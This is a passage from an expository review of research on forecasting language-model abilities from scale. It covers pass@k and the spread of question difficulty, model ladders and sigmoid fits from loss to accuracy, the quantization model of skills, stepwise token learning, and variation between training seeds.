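Averaging over questions can also bend the curve. Suppose every question follows the formula with an exponent of 0.3, but the coefficient c varies across questions according to an exponential distribution, with many easy questions and progressively fewer harder ones. The average success rate is then 1/(1 + M), where M is the average total loss on an answer. The exponent measured from this average would be 0.04 where success is 0.1%, 0.12 where it is 10%, and 0.22 where it is 50%. This looks like accelerated emergence, even though each question's exponent stays at 0.3. Hu and colleagues fitted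 only the average for these tasks, which had 20 questions each, because they reasoned that questions written to test a single skill might not vary much in difficulty. They did not check this by fitting each question separately, so the concave curves are weak evidence against the product rule.

Their own explanation is that a model may contain several circuits, parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation, and that it succeeds if any one of them can solve the question. They took the idea from research on networks that first memorize their training examples and later find a general rule. If each circuit follows its own power law and the best one determines success, then

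log(−log P) = the smallest of (log c_i − α_i log N)

This curve follows one straight line until a steeper one drops below it, so it is concave. To test the idea, Hu and colleagues fitted a smooth blend of two such lines and found that it matched the measurements better than a single line. But the blend includes the single line as a special case, so it could hardly have fitted worse. It also has four adjustable numbers, compared with two for the single line, and there were at most seven models to fit. Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside the models, and they describe their validation as superficial. They fitted these curves after measuring all the models, so they have not shown that anyone could predict accelerated emergence in advance.

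### Repeated attempts and the spread of difficulty

Repeated sampling is also useful in its own right. If a program can check the answers, as it often can for code, it can run the model many times and keep an answer that passes. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a question with success rate p per attempt, and independent attempts, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

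The score for a whole test is the average over its questions, so it depends on how p varies from question to question. The model in the table below succeeds on 10% of single attempts on each of three invented tests.

| Success rates on the questions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 20% | 10% | 58% | 95% |
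| 100% on a tenth of them, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Researchers had found that on real tests, the negative logarithm of pass@k often falls as a power of k. This was puzzling because on any single question, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to the hardest questions. They proved, under mild conditions, that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as k^(−b) for large k exactly when the density of questions with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The evenly spread test in the table has b = 1, so once k is large, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many questions unsolved. A smaller b means more questions that the model almost never solves. They checked this with the public Pythia models on 128 competition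 mathematics problems, and found that the curve was exponential on each problem while the average followed a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law from the spread of difficulty.

Testers can also use this link to learn about questions that a model never solved. After 1,000 attempts per question, a tester cannot tell a rate of 0.01% from 0.001%, but can count the questions with no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of success rates that puts the right share of questions in this group. On simulated data, the error in b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Real data proved harder to predict. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared forecasts from at most 1,000 attempts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. The straight-line method sometimes predicted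 pass rates above 100%, and an earlier method that fits a distribution consistently forecast rates that were too low for large k. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also models the variation between questions, and extends such predictions to different limits on answer length.

Recent agents show the same spread. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Tmax-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, attempted a set of command-line tasks. It completed 55% of them on average in one attempt and 84% in at least one of 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, completed 73% in one attempt. A single-attempt test therefore greatly understated what the smaller model could do. Still, 16% of the tasks remained unsolved after 32 attempts, whereas a model that succeeded 55% of the time on every task would have solved practically all of them.

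More attempts also change how success grows with the size of the training effort. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) sampled Pythia checkpoints on 128 problems each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

with separate values of E, A and α for each k. On GSM8K, the floor E was about 2 for a single attempt and practically zero by 100 attempts, while the exponent rose from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000.

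A floor of 2 would mean that no amount of compute could raise single-attempt success above 14%. The task itself has no such limit, since GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, although its training data included some of the GSM8K training problems. The floor may describe the Pythia training recipe, or it may be a poor extrapolation from weak models. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues held out the checkpoint trained with the most compute, they could predict its result reliably only from models trained with at least about a hundredth of that compute.

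### Fitting whole-task accuracy to compute

A forecaster who can measure success on the whole task in small models may not need its parts at all. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

This is again a straight line in log(−log Q), but for the whole benchmark instead of one answer. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result 1. They ran 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters, then used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations to predict results on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The direct fit was also more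 accurate than two-step prediction, which predicts the loss first and then the benchmark result from the loss.

Krajewski and colleagues compared this formula with a more flexible one whose curve can bend. The flexible formula had a slightly larger average error (2.5 points) but did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. These results support using the simple formula as a general default, but they don't show that accuracy follows a straight line on each benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues don't explain why it should, though they suggest that the mixture of easy and hard questions may be part of the reason.

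They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those results were too noisy, and found that forecasts became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed from task to task. Their method therefore works once an ability has begun to show, but it cannot predict when a flat curve will start to rise, the problem PassUntil was meant to solve.

For harder reasoning tasks, others have looked for a measure that is less noisy than accuracy and takes less compute than thousands of attempts. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was mostly noise and even fell with more training. They had a much stronger model write out solutions and measured the small model's loss on them, giving more weight to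 tokens the strong model was confident about. This loss can be measured even when the small model gives a solution a probability far too low to detect by sampling. With this measure, they predicted the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters to within about 1.5 points on average. However, they first needed results from the large models to learn how the small model's loss related to their scores, so this was closer to filling gaps in a known curve than to forecasting an untrained model. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, they also showed that a relationship learned on one set of training data could carry over to another.

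Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also had models read worked solutions, but recorded 80 statistics, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable. Within training runs, these statistics let the researchers predict accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. The researchers also used them to rank 18 reasoning models from different families on tests they had not used to choose the statistics. Their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. The measure Koh and colleagues developed for models with a shared training recipe reached 0.33.

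## From training loss to accuracy on a single step

To use the product rule, a forecaster has to extrapolate the success rate of each step. Multiple-choice questions are a good test of whether this is possible, because the model makes a single choice and errors cannot accumulate. Even so, accuracy on these questions is harder to forecast than loss.

### Two-step prediction

The usual method is two-step prediction, in which a researcher predicts a large model's loss from its scale and then its accuracy from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to forecast individual tasks. Their first formula has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary text:

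L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the task loss, which is the loss on the text of the correct answers. They divided it by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, so that it depends less on how a model splits text. The second formula is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

accuracy = t − (t − g)/(1 + e^(−k(L − m)))

When the loss is very high, the model is guessing and its accuracy is g. As the loss falls, accuracy rises towards t, which is normally 100%. Accuracy is halfway between g and t when the loss is m, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is steep in the middle because a model tends to start getting a question right once its loss on the right answer falls below some threshold. If many questions have similar thresholds, accuracy rises quickly as the loss passes them.

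The steeper the fitted curve, the more an error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy. In the middle of the curve for MMLU, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the same error changes it by 2.3 points.

### Model ladders

A model ladder is a series of small models that share the design and training data of a large target model. Bhagia and colleagues built a ladder of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the targets' combined compute. They fitted the sigmoid to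 about 1,400 measurements from checkpoints and finished models in the ladder.

For each question, they measured the loss on each option's text and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The table gives their forecast errors in percentage points, first for forecasts based on the task loss and then for those based on the loss on ordinary web text.

| Test | Questions | Task loss, 7B | Task loss, 13B | Web-text loss, 7B | Web-text loss, 13B |
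|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
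| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

With the task loss, the errors on the first four tests are about 2 points or less, and those on the other four average 6.9 points. For a task of ten steps, each with a true success rate of 90%, overestimating that rate by 2 points would raise the forecast for the whole task from 35% to 43%, and underestimating it by 7 points would lower the forecast to 16%.

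Bhagia and colleagues mainly blame noise for the larger errors. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and compared this with the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from its true loss. Across ten tests, the two had a correlation of 0.82. But that figure depends heavily on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, which they had left out of their main eight tests. Without it, their published numbers give a correlation of only about 0.33.

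On the two ARC tests, the fitted formulas may also have underestimated how much larger models would improve. The exponent for parameters was 0.79 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.23 on MMLU, and a larger exponent means that the benefit of added size shrinks faster. According to the formulas, making a model larger than 1.3 billion parameters could lower the loss by only about 0.04 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.31 on MMLU. The target models reached lower losses than predicted, and the accuracy forecasts were too low. The ladder covered only a sevenfold range of sizes, which is a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

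Web-text loss gave much better forecasts than task loss on ARC but worse ones on MMLU, HellaSwag and Social IQa. Bhagia and colleagues generally recommend task loss, partly because it did better on the two largest tests, where chance matters least. They also used the ladder to forecast the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took over 200 times as much compute to train as the entire ladder. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

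These results depend on the question format. Another common format labels the options with letters and asks the model for the letter, so the answer is a single token. In this format the ladder models did no better than chance. The two target models also started at chance, but then their accuracy rose rapidly on all the tests at once, after about 290 billion tokens for the smaller model and 170 billion for the larger. Both models had used 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^22 operations by that point, about six times the compute of the largest ladder model. The match may be a coincidence, since there were only two runs.

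To forecast MMLU accuracy in the lettered format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target runs, from as late as halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way through for the larger. The errors were then below half a point. So accuracy on the same questions can rise steadily in one format and jump suddenly in another, even though both need only one choice.

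### Why a better model can choose a worse answer

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the regularity of loss disappears. They tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed training compute at each stage of the grading:

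1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the options offered. This is called renormalisation, and gives the correct option's share.
4. Give a grade of 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, scores on about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage didn't change this proportion, because the researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, and the second stage preserves that order. Renormalisation cut the proportion to about 40%, and grading cut it further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

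Renormalisation has this effect because it makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a question asks which gas plants use to make sugar, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, helium and methane. The table shows invented probabilities for three models. The last column is the Brier score, here the sum of the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better.

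| Model | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Helium and methane, each | Loss on the right answer | Right answer's share | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 3.91 | 50% | 1 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | 0.5% | 3.22 | 40% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Large | 30% | 8% | 1% | 1.20 | 75% | 1 | 0.10 |

The medium model gives the right answer twice the probability the small model does, but it now gets the question wrong because it has also learned to associate plants with oxygen. Someone who saw only the loss would expect steady improvement. The Brier score also gets worse before it gets better, so a smoother score does not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the Brier score of little help, because it removes the abrupt cutoff but still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

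In the real models, the probabilities of the right and wrong options usually rose together as compute grew. However, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations do not cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change a question's grade, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right answer.

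This explains why single questions are hard to forecast, but accuracy on a whole test can still be predictable. The good results for MMLU and HellaSwag show that the average relationship between loss and accuracy can hold steady from small models to large ones. The further drop at the grading stage also partly reflects the choice of statistic. If every model up to a certain size gets a question wrong and every larger one gets it right, the grades are as regular as they can be, but the rank correlation will exceed 0.75 only if the change comes in the middle half of the models. The drop at renormalisation involves no cutoff, so it is better evidence of a real loss of regularity.

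Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also predicting the probability of each wrong option for each question, but leave open whether this can work. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the task loss with one that accounts for the wrong options. This made accuracy easier to predict from a known loss, reducing the average relative error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it caused large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, the final errors rose from under 1 point to 9 and 10 points.

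### How often single-task curves are regular

The finding that only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably comes from the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues. They tested for a particular kind of regularity, namely whether performance follows a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss:

performance = a × e^(cL) + b

They counted tasks that fit a sigmoid better as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Two-step prediction with a sigmoid might predict some of these tasks once accuracy has started to rise, so a method could forecast more than 39% of tasks.

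Their comparison of two research groups is harder to dismiss. The groups tested ten of the same tasks and used some of the same training data, but their curves sometimes had different shapes. On CommonsenseQA, one group's results changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's improved consistently. The groups had used different prompts and model designs, and one had offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a curve from one published study will hold for another laboratory's models, even on the same test.

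Later in 2025, Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to compute with much more success, but their results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models with one recipe, left out results close to chance, and did not extrapolate far. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing results on a wider range of tasks, and described their conclusion as a judgement on current practice.

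Researchers also disagree about whether predicting the loss first helps. Krajewski and colleagues found a relative error of more than 6% for two-step prediction, against about 2% for the direct fit. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage carrying over into the second. But when Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one, the average error rose above 30 points. Their merged formula had seven adjustable numbers and only 16 finished models to fit, while the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues had two adjustable numbers. The number of quantities to estimate may therefore matter more than the number of stages.

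Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple formula can cover all the shapes these curves take. They trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of a language model's training run, using the model's accuracy so far and the probabilities it gave individual words. The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid. The researchers gave the sigmoid the model's true future loss, so errors in forecasting loss cannot explain its poorer result.

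About 90% of the improvement remained when the network was given only the earlier accuracies, without the loss. This suggests that a task's past accuracies predict its later accuracy better than the model's average loss does. But the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, so it can't replace a ladder for deciding whether to start training a larger model. All the tasks were classification tasks, and tasks that require written answers may behave differently.

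### When forecasts succeed

A forecast is most reliable if the small models already do better than chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) shows how badly ordinary fits can fail when they don't. It uses Delphi, a public series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. On GSM8K, the models below 10^22 operations scored 2% or less, and the largest scored 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the accuracy of models up to 10^22 operations underestimated the largest model's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

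Van Adrichem and colleagues got around the lack of signal by giving the models graded amounts of help. In one version, they showed a model part of a worked solution. In another, they showed the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. With enough help, even small models solved some problems. The researchers then fitted a single sigmoid to all the results, with accuracy depending on

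β1 × log C + β2 × H + β3

where H is the amount of help. On this formula, more help has the same effect as more compute, so small models with help can reveal the shape of the curve that larger models follow without it. To forecast accuracy on the original test, the researchers set H to zero.

With help from the stronger model, models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute were enough to forecast its score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three tests, including some very hard ones, this help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs correct worked solutions. The main results exclude cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they are little use for estimating how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

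Consistent training data and methods matter just as much. The sigmoid that Hu and colleagues tested had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Patel and colleagues found that loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance across 18 reasoning models from different families. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, general knowledge still improved predictably, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. Training after the main run can also change test scores substantially without changing the compute spent on the main run, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, so a forecast for a base model may be wrong for the finished product.

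Repeated training runs reduce the effect of luck. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of many of the smaller Delphi models from different random starting points and added two new levels of compute. Their average error across nine forecasts, each from a different set of smaller models, was 3.3 points. With only one of the original runs at each level, the average error was 10.2 points.

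Finally, even when the formula is right, small errors in the fit grow as the curve is extrapolated further from the data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart at larger scales, mainly because the estimates of the loss floor varied widely. In one comparison of two model designs, using a shared loss floor instead of separate ones changed which design they would expect to perform better at large scale.

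An uncertain loss floor also makes it hard to know how far accuracy can rise. In the MMLU formulas that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, the loss can never fall below 0.45, which limits accuracy to about 77% however large the model is. A floor of 0.40 would raise the limit to 81%. Forecasts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would do little to show which floor is right, because slightly different exponents can offset a lower floor over the range where there are data. But the two floors would lead to very different predictions of when, or whether, a model will reach 80% accuracy.

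## Whether a step is learned gradually or suddenly

The power laws and sigmoids in these forecasts assume that a model improves at a step gradually, so that its early progress helps predict its later progress. A smooth average loss does not guarantee gradual learning. The average covers millions of tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns to predict each token abruptly, as long as it learns them at different times.

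### A smooth curve made of jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered sequence or recalling a particular fact. It assumes that a network has either learned a skill completely or not at all, and that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. It also assumes that these frequencies follow a power law, with the kth skill on the list useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

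If lacking a skill always adds the same amount of loss on the tokens that need it, the avoidable loss of a network with the first n skills is proportional to the combined frequency of the skills it lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the avoidable loss follows the familiar power law N^(−α). The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α + 1), because it takes more text to supply enough examples of a rarer skill.

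In an invented example, each token requires exactly one skill, and a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens require the kth skill. Lacking a skill adds 1 to the loss on each token that requires it. Learning each skill takes a million parameters and 1,000 examples.

| Skill | Share of tokens | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed | Avoidable loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.500 |
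| 2 | 16.7% | 2 million | 6,000 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 3 million | 12,000 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 5 million | 30,000 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 10 million | 110,000 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 100 million | 10.1 million | 0.010 |

The first skill lowers the average loss by 0.5 and the hundredth by only 0.0001, so the later drops are too small to see and the curve looks like a power law. But on the tokens that require skill 10, the loss is 1 for every model with fewer than 10 million parameters and 0 for every larger one. A forecaster whose largest model has 9 million parameters could extrapolate the average loss well but would see no sign that skill 10 was about to appear.

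A loss of 1 corresponds to a 37% chance of getting the token right. If a task has three tokens that require skills 3, 5 and 10, its success rate is 5% in the smallest models, 14% from 3 million parameters, 37% from 5 million and 100% from 10 million. The product rule gives all these figures correctly, but using it to predict them requires already knowing the model size at which each skill is learned.

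### Networks with known skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a problem where they knew the skills in advance. The input was a string of zeros and ones. One part selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits among another 100 contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. In small networks, the average loss fell roughly as a power law with size, data and training time, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent.

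Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explain mathematically why each skill should appear so abruptly. In their simplified network, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one from each layer. The larger one number is, the faster the other grows, so the skill strengthens slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. As a fraction of its full value, its strength after training time t is

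r = 1/(1 + Ae^(−cpt))

where p is the frequency of the skill, A depends on its starting strength, and c depends on the training settings. A skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long to learn. If a skill starts at 0.1% of its full strength, it goes from 10% to 90% in slightly less than a doubling of training time.

Nam and colleagues then tried to predict the behaviour of an ordinary two-layer network. They first trained it on a single skill to measure what it needed, including about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. From these values, they predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each one. The predictions for training time and data worked well. The results for network size varied much more between runs, because some networks used their few neurons for a rarer skill instead of a more common one. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models,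 the time needed to learn each of the five skills also grew as k^(α+1).

The formula also implies that log(r/(1 − r)) rises in a straight line with training time, even while r is far too small to affect the model's answers. Someone who could measure the skill at that stage could therefore predict when it would become visible later in the run. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly describes models that gradually develop useful internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. But in the theory of Nam and colleagues, a network with too few neurons for a skill has a strength of exactly zero, so better measurements of small models would not help. Abrupt learning is therefore a more serious problem for predictions across model sizes than for predictions across checkpoints.

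Later theoretical work supports the general picture but disagrees about the timing. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network with many neurons. It learns each neuron at a sharply defined time, but the total error still falls smoothly. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another at a steady pace. In the invented example, if each skill took as long as the first, the network would learn the hundredth after 200,000 tokens instead of 10.1 million. The skills would be learned in the same order, but the forecast for the hundredth would be wrong by a factor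 of about 50.

Skills can also depend on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) states that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. On 64 equally difficult tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues, frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task.

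Minniti and colleagues also combined pairs of skills into one task. With only the first skill, a network could determine the answer for half the inputs but had to guess between two equally likely answers for the rest. The loss on one such task fell to the level expected from the first skill alone, plateaued, and dropped again when the network learned the second skill. A forecaster who had measured only the first drop could easily have mistaken the plateau for a loss floor.

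### Single tokens in real language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, in which the skills are not labeled. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attribute this to several skills helping to predict the same token, but acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual. If models had either learned each token or not, the losses would also be expected to fall into two groups, but they did not.

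Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways during training. They found sudden improvements in arithmetic and English that were not visible in the overall average loss.

The largest test on real text comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. In one, they followed the losses on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They also compared 50 runs with different amounts of data, and 60 models of different sizes that all had the same amount of data. For each token, they fitted a sigmoid:

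loss = b + Δ/(1 + e^(λ(a − τ)))

Here a is the training time, amount of data or model size. The loss falls by Δ to a final level of b, and λ sets how sharp the fall is. The midpoint of the fall, τ, is the token's learning time.

The number of tokens fell with later learning times, roughly following a power law. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, and tokens that depended on distant context were learned later than those that depended on nearby words. Code had the latest average learning time of any type of text.

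Wang and colleagues then tested whether these learning times could explain the shape of the average loss curve. They lined up the falls by their midpoints and averaged them into one typical shape, then placed a copy at each token's learning time and added the copies. The result closely matched the measured rate at which the average loss fell, whether they varied training time, data or model size. In further tests on models with 19 million parameters, using different training texts and ways of splitting text into tokens, this reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

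Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because curves that fit the individual tokens well must also fit their average. One shape also fit all the tokens, which is more informative because it means that differences in timing matter most. A control experiment on arithmetic problems supports this conclusion. When easy and hard problems were equally common, the average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law.

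The results are weaker evidence that steps switch from failure to success. The median fall in a token's loss was about 0.8, which multiplies the probability of the right token by 2.3. That could raise a step's success rate from 20% to 45%, for instance, but not from near 0% to near 100%. A sigmoid also captures only the largest fall, so it can fit a token's loss curve reasonably well even if several smaller improvements contribute. The loss on real tokens therefore seems to fall mostly within limited periods, but the quantization model's all-or-nothing skills are an idealization.

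### The same model trained again

Chance also affects when a model learns something, and sometimes whether it learns it at all. Every training run starts from random parameters and usually goes through the training text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a run changing only the seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the models had to complete the second copy of a short string of digits. All ten models of each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run,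 the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints, usually less than 1% of the training run apart.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that transformers use to draw information from earlier tokens. To copy a digit, a model has to attend to the right place in the first string. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Replacing up to 16 patterns recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint did worse because the model had not yet found them. In experiments on artificial data, longer inputs made the patterns harder to find, and giving a network the right pattern removed the delay.

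The study covers simple abilities in small models and mainly tests each ability with a single prompt. The models often learned different prompts for the same task at different times, so accuracy on a test with many prompts would rise more gradually than accuracy on any one of them.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar role for chance in a larger model. They randomized the final layer of Qwen2.5, a public language model, and trained the model again on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each of two sizes. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 500 million parameters fell into two groups. One group scored close to zero because its models failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing or better. The split mostly reflects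 whether a model had learned the format, which is only one step in answering a question.

Averages over many questions are much steadier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained most of the Pythia models with different seeds and found that models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests, with only two outliers among 50 runs. But they often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement must come from guessing, since these small models did no better than chance on several tests.

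### Why an average of runs can mislead

Suppose a model either learns a step and gets it right 90% of the time, or fails to learn it and never gets it right. Across many training runs at each of five increasing model sizes, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of models learn the step. The average accuracy rises smoothly from 9% to 81%. At the middle size the average is 45%, but each model's accuracy is either 0% or 90%.

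A researcher who trained one model at each size would see a single jump from failure to success about 57% of the time, and the jump could come at any of four places. About 41% of the time, the ability would appear and then disappear at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues found a related effect on a counting task. Average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

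The same problem affects the product rule. Suppose each training run has a 50% chance of producing a model that has learned the first step and, independently, a 50% chance for the second, and that models always get a learned step right. The average success rates multiply to 25%. A quarter of the models always succeed at the whole task and the rest always fail, so 25% is the share of runs that produce a capable model, not the success rate of any one model. A developer who can afford only one large training run will get one kind of model or the other.

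Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting the probability that a run learns an ability separately from how well a successful run performs. In their addition experiments, successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, but they were a minority until the networks were larger. A researcher who trains only one model at each size may thus first see an ability at a size much larger than the smallest that can learn it. Repeating runs would reveal the difference, but researchers can rarely afford to do this for the largest models.

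### Predicting learning times instead of curves

If a model learns a step suddenly, past success rates on that step are poor predictors of later ones. They may stay flat until the jump, or rise so late that a curve fitted to them greatly underestimates later success, as with the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues reported. A forecaster could instead try to predict when a model will learn the step, using how often the step appears in the training text and when other steps are learned. Nam and colleagues did this successfully for skills they had designed themselves.

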